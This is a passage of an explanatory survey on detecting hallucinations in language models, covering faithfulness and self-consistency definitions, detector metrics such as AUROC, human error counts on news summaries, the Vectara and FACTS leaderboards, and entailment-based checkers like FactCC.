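# Consistency checking for hallucination in language models, from summary faithfulness to self-consistency

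## What can a generated text be consistent with?

Consistency checking methods look for hallucinations, meaning unsupported or false statements, in text generated by a language model. A checker compares the text with the document the model had to summarise, another passage of the same output, or further answers from the same model, rather than looking facts up. Researchers developed the early checks for automatic summaries, where the original article was always available. When people began asking chatbots open questions, there was often no such article, so checkers compared the model's repeated answers with each other instead.

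### Why one prompt yields different answers

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far, and a decoding procedure picks one and adds it to the text. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Sampling picks one at random according to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.3 is chosen about three times in ten. Because each prediction depends on the tokens already chosen, one unlikely pick near the beginning can change the rest of the answer.

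Developers can adjust how random the sampling is. A low temperature setting puts nearly all the probability on the most likely tokens, while a high one gives rarer tokens a larger share. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability passes a chosen threshold. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that temperature changes how widely the decoding procedure ranges over the model's existing probabilities, not what the model has learned. Sampling many answers to one prompt therefore gives a rough picture of how the model spreads its probability over the possible answers.

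Answers often differ even at temperature zero, where decoding is greedy and they should be identical. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts differed because the server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and rounding makes the sums slightly different. When the order was fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical.

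Queens is part of New York City, so the two versions differ in wording but agree about Feynman. A comparison of sampled answers therefore has to compare their meanings. Semantic entropy does this by measuring how widely the answers spread over different meanings.

### The possible comparisons

A source is the document a user gives a model and expects it to stay within. An invented example is "The Velden Museum opened in 1931. Its founder was a botanist."

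A checker can compare a model's summary with the source, or compare parts of the summary with each other. If one line says a museum opened in 1931 and a later line says its first visitors arrived in 1920, the summary contains an error that the checker can detect without the source.

If a model is asked when a museum opened and there is no source text, a checker can compare the answer only with other model output. It can sample ten answers and see whether the years match, and some methods also use a second model's answers. A related technique, self-consistency decoding, samples several worked solutions to a problem and keeps the most frequent final answer. It uses agreement to choose an answer, whereas a hallucination detector uses it to decide how far to trust one.

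The easiest comparison to forget is between the source and itself. A longer document about the museum might give 1931 on one page and 1934 on another. Whichever year the summary gives, one page supports it and another contradicts it. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) lists self-contradictory inputs among the causes of hallucination. A checker built to assume that the source is coherent will report the document's error as an error in the summary.

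### Checking claim by claim

A claim is one statement in a text that a reader can check separately. Suppose the model writes, "Founded by a botanist, the Velden Museum opened in 1913 beside a lake." That sentence contains three claims. The source supports the claim that a botanist founded the museum and contradicts the claim that it opened in 1913. It neither supports nor contradicts the claim that the museum opened beside a lake, so that claim is unsupported.

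*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) uses a notation that distinguishes unsupported claims from contradicted ones. In this notation, claims(a) is the set of claims in a text a, and S is the source. S ⊨ c means that the source gives sufficient evidence for claim c, and S ⊨ ¬c means that it contradicts c. A claim is unsupported when neither holds. A checker that has shown only the absence of support, S ⊭ c, has not shown that the source contradicts c.

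With this notation the properties that consistency checks are about come out as follows:

- Faithfulness: S ⊨ c for every c in claims(a). The source supports every claim, whether or not the source is right.
- Factual correctness: every c in claims(a) is true of the world. No source appears in the definition.
- Self-consistency: no claim in claims(a) contradicts the others taken together. For several answers, pool the claims of all of them.

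A remark such as "the museum is charming" is hard to call true or false, and Valjakka and colleagues test the truth only of specific claims like dates, names and numbers. Checks on repeated answers usually require more than the absence of contradiction. "In 1931" and "between the wars" are compatible, but a method that counts how many samples give the same answer may well put them in separate groups.

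Many papers use the terms intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination, which correspond only roughly to contradicted and unsupported claims. The match is close in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022), where intrinsic output contradicts the source and extrinsic output cannot be verified from it. For example, a summary that dates the approval of an Ebola vaccine to 2021 is intrinsic if the article gives 2019. An earlier paper, *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), defines the terms by where the material came from. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the document, while an extrinsic one adds material that the document does not contain. One of the machine-written news summaries in their human study began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions both Khan and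 the mayoralty but does not settle whether Khan had ever been mayor. Maynez and colleagues class the phrase as intrinsic, although on their own account the article merely fails to confirm it.

### Faithful, true and self-consistent

Suppose the Velden source contains a misprint and the museum in fact opened in 1934. A summary that gives 1931 is then faithful but false. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) uses an example based on a real album, Taylor Swift's *1989*, which the source text misprints as *1988*. A summary that copies the misprint is faithful to the source but factually wrong. Correcting the title without saying so would make the summary accurate, but it would no longer be faithful.

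A true statement in a summary is unfaithful if the source either doesn't support it or contradicts it. One of the articles in the study by Maynez and colleagues covers a London mayoral election without giving its year, and a model's summary correctly added "2016". In *FaithBench* (2024), a test set of summaries, "water is odorless" counts as a hallucination if the passage states that water has a smell. Whether a summary may add true background depends on taste and purpose. Maynez and colleagues accept such additions when they make for better summaries, and report no consensus among researchers. In a summary of a patient's notes, most readers would surely want no such additions.

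A text can also agree with itself and be false throughout. If a model gives the same wrong answer, such as "1913", in every sample, it has made a self-consistent error. To find persistent errors, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, put each question to a model in 30 paraphrases, with different instructions and five decoding settings. For some questions, none of the responses was correct or expressed uncertainty. They call these errors confabulations, a slightly broader category than self-consistent errors because the wrong answers may differ from one phrasing to the next. Whether an error counts as a confabulation also depends on which phrasings the researchers tried, since one more paraphrase might have produced the right answer.

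The properties are partly related. Anything faithful to a true source is also true. Two claims that contradict each other cannot both be true, so a contradiction proves that at least one is wrong, but does not show which. If six samples give 1931 and four give 1913, at least four of the ten are wrong. Ten matching answers, however, may all be right or all be wrong. Every check that works without a source therefore relies on contradictions to detect errors, and cannot prove that consistent answers are correct.

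### What authors mean by hallucination

"Hallucination" usually means either generated content that the source does not support or, where there is no source, generated content that is false. Authors switch between these senses, and several have proposed their own definitions.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, give an example that two fields might judge differently. A prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where he lives, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher in summarisation might call the reply a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a researcher in question answering might call it correct. Liu, Gangal and colleagues propose that test designers specify the reference used to judge claims and a rule for conflicts between references. Each claim is then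 judged true, false or unknown, and only false claims count as hallucinations. The scheme is clear but less neutral than the paper's title suggests. The lake beside the Velden Museum would be unknown, and so not a hallucination, unless the test's designer decides that whatever the source omits is false. Maynez and colleagues count the lake as a hallucination without needing such a rule.

Bang and colleagues keep the word "extrinsic" but apply it to output that is inconsistent with the model's training data. Under their definition, a model whose training ended in 2023 and which names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics is out of date after the 2024 Games, but it has not hallucinated. This definition is hard to apply because outsiders can seldom inspect the training data, and Bang and colleagues themselves use Wikipedia as a stand-in for it. Kim and colleagues want to reserve "hallucination"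 for errors that a model states without any sign of doubt. In their audit of papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences, only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error.

These choices affect published hallucination rates. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* defines the rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that are not correct, including refusals. A model that gets 90 questions right, 8 wrong and declines 2 has a rate of 80%. Vectara, a company that ranks models by their summaries, also publishes a hallucination rate, but it checks each summary against the source article and counts only the articles that the model summarised. A model could lower that rate by refusing the hard articles, so Vectara also reports how often each model answers.

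### Entailment models and language-model judges

Much of the work on automatic checking uses entailment models, also called natural language inference (NLI) models, to decide whether S ⊨ c. These classifiers take two texts and estimate whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. Entailment here is looser than in logic. A text entails a claim if a typical reader would infer from the text that the claim is most likely true. The Velden source entails "A scientist founded the museum", since readers know that botanists are scientists. It leaves open "The museum exhibits plants", though that is a fair guess. Entailment also has a direction, so "opened in 1931" entails "opened in the 1930s", but the reverse does not hold.

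A language-model judge is a language model prompted to assess whether a text is faithful or correct. It needs no special training and can give reasons for its verdict, but it has to infer from the prompt which property to assess. Valjakka and colleagues gave the same judges one prompt about faithfulness and another about factual correctness, and the verdicts changed. This matters when researchers use judges to label test data. An entailment model can't be switched between the two properties in this way. Given only a reference answer (the answer supplied with a test question), it cannot distinguish an unsupported claim that is true from one that is false.

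Either tool can serve as a source checker, that is, any automatic method that scores a text for faithfulness to its source.

### Reading a detector's score

Suppose a test set holds 100 summaries, 20 of them unfaithful, and a detector flags 16 of the unfaithful summaries and 8 of the faithful ones. Precision is the share of flagged summaries that are unfaithful, here 16/24, or 0.67. Recall is the share of unfaithful summaries that the detector flags, here 16/20, or 0.80. Accuracy is 88%, which sounds better than it is, because a detector that flagged nothing would reach 80%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging recall with the share of faithful summaries left unflagged, here 72/80. This detector scores 0.85, and one that flags nothing scores 0.5.

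All these figures depend on a threshold, the score above which the detector flags an item, but AUROC does not. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen hallucinated item above a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1. If two hallucinated items score 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the hallucinated item scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

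What a score means for a user depends on how common hallucinations are. Here is the same detector, with recall 0.80 and a false alarm on one sound item in ten, applied to 1,000 items:

| Hallucinated items | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 0.89 |
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 16 | 98 | 0.14 |

Balanced accuracy is 0.85 in every row. In the last row, six flags out of seven are false alarms.

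*External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) reports results for detectors that had to find the tokens at which a hallucination begins, which made up 2.4% of all tokens. Two of the detectors reached an AUROC of about 0.90, but the area under their precision-recall curves, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, was only 0.33 and 0.36. That is far above the 0.024 expected from guessing, though a user would still see many false alarms.

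Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC curves, which AUROC summarizes, can mislead readers when one class is rare. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) replies that AUROC has the same probabilistic meaning at any class balance. Both points are valid, because AUROC measures how well a detector ranks items, but someone who has to read the flagged items also needs to know its precision. According to *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), no AUROC value is enough to show that a model is useful.

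The share of hallucinated answers varies widely between test sets. HaluEval, a common one, is balanced by design, although *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that real use is skewed. Valjakka and colleagues marked answers by hand for factual correctness and found 30% hallucinated on one set of questions and 72% on another. A high share can make a poor detector look good. In *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026), a detector called RadFlag had a precision-recall area of 0.73 on the answers of one medical model. But 76.5% of those answers were hallucinated, so random flagging would have scored slightly higher, and RadFlag's AUROC was 0.37, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

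## How often do models depart from a source they have been given?

In the first studies to count unfaithful summaries, human readers found errors in about 30% of summaries, and in more than 70% for one unusual set of BBC articles. By late 2025, the best model on a widely used leaderboard gave unfaithful summaries about 3% of the time, while several of the most capable models did so more than 10% of the time. The leaderboard uses an automatic judge and different texts, so the drop from 30% to 3% does not measure progress.

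### The first counts

Before 2017, people who built summarisers mostly measured how much of the important content a summary kept. In *Faithful to the Original*, Cao, Wei and colleagues (2017) checked whether that content was right. They used Gigaword, which pairs the first sentence of each news article with its headline, and had a standard model of the time shorten the sentences to headline length. They read 100 of the outputs and judged 68 faithful, 27 fake and 5 too incomplete to classify. Later papers often give the fake share as "30% of summaries". With a sample of 100, the margin on that share is roughly 19% to 36%, and the inputs were single sentences rather than full articles.

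One of those sentences reported a delay in the repatriation of Bosnian Muslims after the UN refugee agency pulled out of a scheme to return refugees. The model wrote that the Muslims were postponed and that the agency had pulled out of Bosnia. Nearly every word came from the source, but the model combined them wrongly. Cao and colleagues noticed that it tended to treat the words nearest a verb as its subject or object. When they gave a second model short facts extracted from each source sentence, such as who did what, the number of fake summaries fell from 27 to 6.

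Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, got a similar figure for full news articles. They read 200 summaries from randomly chosen abstractive models, which write new sentences rather than copying them from the article, and found consistency errors in 60. A reader could have guessed the truth behind some of these errors, but hardly from the summary that said Brady Olson "opened fire on Monday morning". In the article, Olson was a teacher who tackled a student gunman.

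### The BBC summaries

The much higher figure comes from Maynez and colleagues, who ran a larger and more careful study using XSum, a set of 226,711 BBC articles. Each article opens with a one-sentence introduction by the journalist. In XSum, that sentence is removed and used as the reference summary, the text that a model should approximate.

They drew 500 articles at random and collected five summaries of each, four from models and one from the journalist. Three trained annotators read each of the 2,500 summaries, marked every stretch of text that the article did not support, and labelled it intrinsic (misusing the article's own material) or extrinsic (adding material from elsewhere). A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three annotators had marked at least one word in common. Annotators then used Wikipedia and Google to judge whether the models' hallucinated summaries were still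 true.

| Who wrote the summary | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either | Extrinsic but true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTGen, a recurrent network that can copy words | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 2.2% |
| TConvS2S, a convolutional network | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 5.0% |
| TranS2S, a transformer trained from scratch | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 3.4% |
| BertS2S, a transformer with pretraining | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 6.6% |
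| BBC journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% | not judged |

Every percentage in the table, including those in the last column, is a share of all 500 summaries. BertS2S added unsupported material in 64.1% of its summaries, and 6.6% of its summaries had such additions but were still true. So about one in ten of its summaries with additions was true. For the four models together, the figure is about one in sixteen. The paper's text gives 6.6% as the share of BertS2S's hallucinations that were factual, which does not match the table.

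Even one in ten probably understates how many of the individual additions were correct, since annotators judged each summary as a whole. The model that correctly added "2016" to its summary of the London election also named a Conservative MP called Zac Goldwin, who does not exist. Maynez and colleagues therefore class that summary as false, correct year and all. (They left this model out of the human count because of its poor automatic scores.)

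The journalists' row explains much of the table. More than three-quarters of the BBC's own sentences contained something that the article below them did not support, because journalists put a name or a date in the introduction and see no need to repeat it. A model trained on these pairs of introductions and articles learns to add details missing from the article, but unlike the journalist, it often lacks the information to get them right. The training data can't explain everything, though, because the models also misused the article's own material in 17% to 20% of summaries, against 7.4% for the journalists.

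Maynez and colleagues chose one-sentence summaries partly because they are easy to annotate. They argued that if models hallucinate in these, they must also hallucinate in longer summaries, which are harder to write. Later studies found that they do, but less often.

### Why the standard score missed the errors

None of these errors had much effect on ROUGE, the score that nearly every summarisation paper reported. ROUGE counts the words that a generated summary shares with a reference summary, and it never looks at the source. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest run of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing the matches by the length of the generated summary gives precision, dividing them by the length of the reference gives recall, and the usual score, F1, combines the two:

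F1 = 2 × matches / (length of summary + length of reference)

Suppose that the reference for the Velden Museum text is "The Velden Museum opened in 1931." Here are two possible summaries:

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Velden Museum opened in 1913. | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| The museum dates from 1931. | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |

The first summary matches five words out of six, despite having the wrong year. The second is correct but shares only "the", "museum" and "1931" with the reference. ROUGE penalises a wrong date the same as any other changed word, so a harmless paraphrase that changes several words is penalised more. The summary about the postponed Muslims is nine words long and shares four words with its five-word reference headline, so its ROUGE-1 is 8/14, or 0.57. Cao and colleagues point out that this is a high score for a nearly useless summary.

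Reference summaries can also contain material that the source doesn't support. Most of those in XSum do, so a model scores higher on ROUGE if it reproduces this material than if it leaves it out.

Kryściński and colleagues tested how closely ROUGE follows human judgement. They collected the summaries that 13 systems had written for 100 articles, and five people rated each summary for consistency with its article. The correlation with these ratings was 0.08 for ROUGE-1 and 0.03 for ROUGE-2, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Additional references give a paraphrase more chances to match, but the ROUGE-1 correlation was only 0.03 with ten references per article. On XSum, Maynez and colleagues found a somewhat stronger but still weak correlation of 0.20 for ROUGE-1.

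Developers who relied on ROUGE also had little reason to value copying, the safest way to stay faithful. Kryściński and colleagues report that taking the first three sentences of a news article as its summary scored 40.2 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, while the ten abstractive models they examined scored between 39.5 and 41.5.

### What kinds of error models made

A single faithful-or-not label doesn't distinguish a wrong date from an invented quotation. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) sorted errors into seven types in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*. The examples below are invented, and the source is again "The Velden Museum opened in 1931. Its founder was a botanist."

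| Type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | the verb or relation | The Velden Museum closed in 1931. |
| Entity | who or what takes part | The museum's founder was a banker. |
| Circumstance | time, place or manner | The museum opened in 1913. |
| Coreference | a pronoun points to the wrong thing, or to nothing | The museum opened in 1931. They were botanists. |
| Discourse link | the connection between statements | The museum opened in 1931, so its founder became a botanist. |
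| Out of article | information that the source lacks | The museum opened beside a lake. |
| Grammar | too garbled to check | The museum botanist opened was founder. |

The first three types usually produce contradicted claims, and out-of-article errors are unsupported claims. Coreference and discourse-link errors are harder to classify, because the source may support each statement but not the way the summary connects them. A checker that looks at one sentence at a time can easily miss these errors.

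Pagnoni and colleagues had three crowd workers label each sentence of 2,250 summaries. Five models wrote 1,250 of these from CNN and Daily Mail articles, and four models wrote the other 1,000 from XSum articles. A summary counted as wrong if most annotators found an error in any of its sentences. This was true of 43% of the CNN and Daily Mail summaries and 92% of the XSum summaries. They report an overall rate of 60%, but their figures for the two sets imply about 65%.

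Entity and coreference errors were the most frequent types in the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, which run to about three sentences. In XSum, the most common were out-of-article and entity errors, as expected from its references. Pretraining helped on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, where the two pretrained models had errors in 23% and 27% of their summaries, compared with 74% for an older recurrent network. Most of the reduction was in relation, entity and circumstance errors, so coreference and discourse-link errors made up a larger share of those that remained.

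The error-type labels are less reliable than the error counts. On average, 91% of annotators agreed with the majority on whether a sentence contained an error. When all three annotators agreed that a sentence was wrong, only 74% agreed with the majority on the type of error.

Pagnoni and colleagues also used the error types to examine ROUGE. They found that ROUGE-L did best at detecting material from outside the article, because such material tends to add words that the reference lacks. It did not track wrong relations, entities or circumstances such as dates.

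Human estimates of how often the same model is unfaithful can differ by ten percentage points. BertS2S, which appears in both human studies of XSum, was unfaithful in 73% of its summaries according to Maynez and colleagues and in 83% according to Pagnoni and colleagues. The two teams used different articles and different rules. Maynez and colleagues required three annotators to agree on a word, while Pagnoni and colleagues required only a majority and also counted garbled grammar.

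### Vectara's leaderboard

Reading thousands of summaries by hand for every new model is too slow and expensive, so current rates come from automatic judges. The best-known source is the *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2023), run by Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from a company's documents. It reported hallucination rates of 3.0% for GPT-4, 3.5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 5.1% for the largest Llama 2 model.

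The method has changed little since then. Vectara sends each article to a model with a prompt asking for a concise, factual summary. The current prompt tells the model to use only the information in the passage, not to infer anything, and to keep the summary under 20% of the passage's length. It also gives the model a fixed sentence for declining if the text is unusable. A classifier called HHEM then scores each summary against its article from 0 to 1. Any summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated, regardless of how many unsupported claims it contains.

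In late 2025 Vectara replaced its original set of 1,000 articles. By then the leading models had similar scores, and even in the 2023 table GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo differed by about five summaries. The new set has more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, in fields including law, medicine, finance and sport. Vectara classes about half of them as low complexity, such as a first-person piece about panic attacks. The rest are harder, such as a manual page on how a processor's pins determine the way it starts up. Vectara keeps the articles private, which makes it harder for developers to tune a model to them.

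Rates rose sharply on the new set. The lowest at its launch was 3.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap Google model. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest and strongest model, had a rate of 13.6% and missed the top 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Models did worse on complex articles than on simple ones, and generally worse on longer articles. All of these models now have successors, so the figures apply to late 2025 and not to the models people were using at the end of 2026.

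Vectara sells the commercial version of HHEM that does the scoring and a tool that corrects the hallucinations HHEM finds, and its announcement of the new leaderboard recommends both. High hallucination rates are good advertising for these products, and outsiders cannot rerun the test because the articles are private. The figures may still be accurate, but these are reasons to want a second source.

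A more basic problem is that the published rate includes the classifier's own mistakes. If HHEM wrongly flagged three faithful summaries in every hundred, a model that never hallucinated would still have a rate of 3%. Small differences near the top of the table may therefore partly reflect which models' writing styles the classifier is less likely to flag. A later section compares such classifiers with human readers.

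### FACTS Grounding

Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding is that second source, and it covers more than summarization. Each of its 1,719 examples combines a long document, an instruction to the model and a user's request. Language-model judges check each response in two stages (Google DeepMind, 2024). They first disqualify responses that don't properly address the request, because a model could otherwise get a perfect score by replying with something too vague to be wrong. They then check whether the document supports the response. The original version used three judges from different companies (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), and the final score averages their verdicts.

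A second version with new judges followed a year later. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports its results for 15 models, along with scores on FACTS Parametric, a separate test in which models answer factual questions from memory. Some of the results are below, and the grounding scores have margins of error between two and three points.

| Model | Grounded in the document | Correct from memory |
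|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 51.5% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |
| o4-mini | 29.3% | 20.5% |

Even the best model failed on about a quarter of the examples. Newer models were not always better. Gemini 3 Pro scored five points below Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 scored almost twenty points below GPT-5.

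The two columns list faithfulness and factual knowledge separately. OpenAI's o3 answered far more questions correctly from memory than Claude 4.5 Opus did, but it was much worse at keeping to a document. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on memory and five points lower on grounding. This may be because a model that knows more has more to add, but greater knowledge does not always make a model less faithful, since Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Flash on both tests.

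Google DeepMind also has an interest in the outcome, since it makes the Gemini models that hold three of the top four places for grounding. As a safeguard, Google's data competition platform, Kaggle, runs the evaluations, and some prompts stay private.

### Do reasoning models do worse?

Reasoning models, which generate a long stretch of working before they answer, did badly on Vectara's new articles. Gemini 3 Pro and the models that Vectara lists with hallucination rates above 10% are all reasoning models, while most of the models with the lowest rates answer directly. Vectara had earlier reported that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, hallucinated more than DeepSeek-V3. This comparison is more informative than most because DeepSeek built both models on the same base.

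The FACTS results do not show the same pattern. Reasoning models are at both ends of the table, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 near the top and o3 and o4-mini at the bottom. GPT-4.1, which does not reason before answering, scored nine points above o3 and 24 below GPT-5. GPT-5's high score suggests that reasoning does not by itself make models unfaithful.

The tasks may account for some of the disagreement. Vectara asks for a short summary and forbids inference, so reasoning about a passage's implications can only make a model more likely to add something. A FACTS request may require combining several parts of a document, where reasoning could help. Neither leaderboard can isolate the effect of reasoning, because models from different families also differ in size, training and style. A cleaner test would run one model on the same documents with reasoning on and then off. On the evidence so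 far, reasoning models are more likely to depart from the source when asked for a strict summary, but not across tasks in general.

### Why rates from different leaderboards cannot be compared

Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 13.6% on Vectara's leaderboard, which put it outside the top 25. It failed 31% of the FACTS examples but ranked fourth of 15. The gap is larger for GPT-4.1, which failed 54% of the FACTS examples but had a rate of 11.94% on FaithJudge, another leaderboard connected with Vectara (*EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster*, 2025).

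Some of the difference comes from what counts as a failure. Vectara leaves refusals out of its rate, but FACTS counts an unhelpful answer as a failure even if every claim in it is supported. So subtracting a FACTS score from 100 does not give a hallucination rate.

Length also affects the scores, because both leaderboards pass or fail a whole response. Suppose each claim a model writes has a 1% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others. A summary with five claims then contains an error about 5% of the time, and an answer with thirty claims about 26% of the time. The failure rate is about five times higher for the longer answer, even though the error rate per claim is the same. Vectara publishes the average length of each model's summaries, so readers can at least check whether a model with a low rate writes very short ones.

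A score can depend as much on the judge as on the model. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a page that collects published scores, lists Gemini 2.5 Flash at 85.3% on the original version of the test. The model scored 69.9% on the second version, which Cheng and colleagues describe as an update with improved judges, so most of the 15-point drop is probably due to stricter marking.

For the same reasons, the early human counts don't provide a baseline for the current tables. Cao and colleagues read headline-length summaries of single sentences, while HHEM scores summaries of documents of up to 32,000 tokens. To measure how much models have improved, we would need to give old and new models the same documents and mark the results in the same way. Models within one table were tested this way, so their order means more than the rates themselves, provided that the gaps are larger than the margins of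 error and the judge isn't biased towards one model's writing style.

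## How does an entailment model check a text against its source?

To check a summary with an entailment model, a developer gives the model the source as the first text and the summary as the second. A low probability of entailment suggests a hallucination, which in this section means content that the source does not support. When researchers first used this method to pick better summaries, the share of incorrect summaries rose slightly. The models had learned from pairs of short sentences, while a news article has dozens. Later work mostly changed the training data, the size of the pieces of text that the model compares, or both.

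### Entailment models off the shelf

A summariser can usually produce many candidate summaries of an article and output the one it rates most probable. Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, kept all the candidates, scored each with an entailment model, and ranked the highest-scoring one first. For each sentence in a candidate, they took the highest entailment score from any source sentence, then averaged these scores over the candidate. They used the highest score because one source sentence is enough to support a summary sentence, and the average because every summary sentence needs support.

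They first tried five entailment models on 107 news articles, each with five candidate summaries, at least one correct and at least one incorrect. The summariser's first choice was wrong for 42.1% of the articles. Choosing with two of the entailment models instead raised this error rate, and choosing with two others lowered it by three or four percentage points. BERT, the strongest of the five on ordinary entailment tests, lowered it to 28.0%.

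The BERT model was not ready in time for the final test, so Falke and colleagues used an older one called ESIM, which had given a small improvement. On 100 new articles, with 100 candidates for each, the share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%. Reranking replaced 11 incorrect summaries with correct ones and 14 correct summaries with incorrect ones. The difference is too small to show that reranking did harm, but there is no sign that it helped. The larger pool may have made the task harder, because the model is more likely to have overrated the top scorer among 100 candidates.

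In a simpler experiment, Falke and colleagues paired each of 373 source sentences with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence. ESIM ranked the incorrect sentence above the correct one in 32.4% of cases and BERT in 35.9%, compared with 16.1% for human readers. One source sentence said that a house built for a former Australian prime minister had opened for inspection a day after his death. The incorrect summary was "the home was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing". All five models gave it an entailment probability of at least 96%.

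Every word of that summary comes from the source. Entailment models tend to treat shared words as evidence of support, and summarisers often make errors by recombining the source's own words, so the checkers were weak at detecting these errors. Falke and colleagues also blamed the training data, which contained little that resembled news. *Adversarial NLI for Factual Correctness in Text Summarisation Models* (2020) reports higher accuracy on the same dataset after adding ANLI, a collection of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool entailment models, to the training data.

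### Training on corrupted sentences

One remedy for entailment data that doesn't resemble summaries is to make data that does. Paying people to label summaries is slow and expensive, so Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, created errors automatically. They took single sentences from CNN and Daily Mail articles, changed them by rule, and trained a BERT classifier called FactCC to tell whether each changed sentence still agreed with its article. Here are the changes applied to an invented sentence, "By 1931 Brandt had opened her museum in Velden."

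| Change | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, by translating into another language and back | Brandt had opened her Velden museum by 1931. | consistent |
| Swap a name for another from the article | By 1931 Brandt had opened her museum in Linz. | inconsistent |
| Swap a number or date for another from the article | By 1950 Brandt had opened her museum in Velden. | inconsistent |
| Swap a pronoun | By 1931 Brandt had opened his museum in Velden. | inconsistent |
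| Add or remove "not" | By 1931 Brandt had not opened her museum in Velden. | inconsistent |
| Repeat or drop a word at random | By 1931 Brandt had had opened her museum in Velden. | unchanged |

The rules produced about a million examples, roughly half of them inconsistent. Some were crude because the rules treated names of people, places and institutions as interchangeable, which turned one football coach into "Charlton coach Bordeaux".

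FactCC, a BERT classifier, compares each summary sentence with the whole article, because a single source sentence may be unclear without its neighbours. On 503 hand-labelled sentences from real summarisers, it reached a balanced accuracy of 74%. The same BERT model trained on ordinary entailment data reached 52%, compared with 50% for guessing. A second version of FactCC highlights the part of the summary that looks wrong and the relevant part of the article. In an article about the guitarist B.B. King's stay in hospital, the publicist Angela Moore says that King is back home. A summariser wrote "Angela Moore was back home resting and enjoying time with his grandchildren", and the classifier marked the name as the error. Crowd workers took an average of 178 seconds per check with such highlights and 225 seconds without them.

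This approach is limited because its rules produce only the errors their writers anticipated. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, trained several classifiers on artificial errors. The classifiers scored over 90% on artificial errors held out from training and about 75% on real summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. On XSum, a BBC dataset whose reference summaries often contain details missing from the article, they scored between 51% and 54%, barely better than guessing.

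FactCC takes its replacement names and numbers from the same article, so its corrupted sentences misuse the source's material but never add outside information. In Goyal and Durrett's sample of XSum summaries, 60% of the errors were such additions, and a classifier trained on swaps gets no examples of them. Kryściński and colleagues had themselves noticed that FactCC missed common-sense mistakes, which people spot at once but are hard to turn into a rule.

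Human labels worked better, at least on the same kind of text. Goyal and Durrett used 2,000 XSum summaries in which annotators had marked the unsupported words, and reached 79% on other XSum summaries. The gain did not carry over to CNN and Daily Mail summaries, where the best classifier trained on XSum scored 56%.

### Checking one grammatical link at a time

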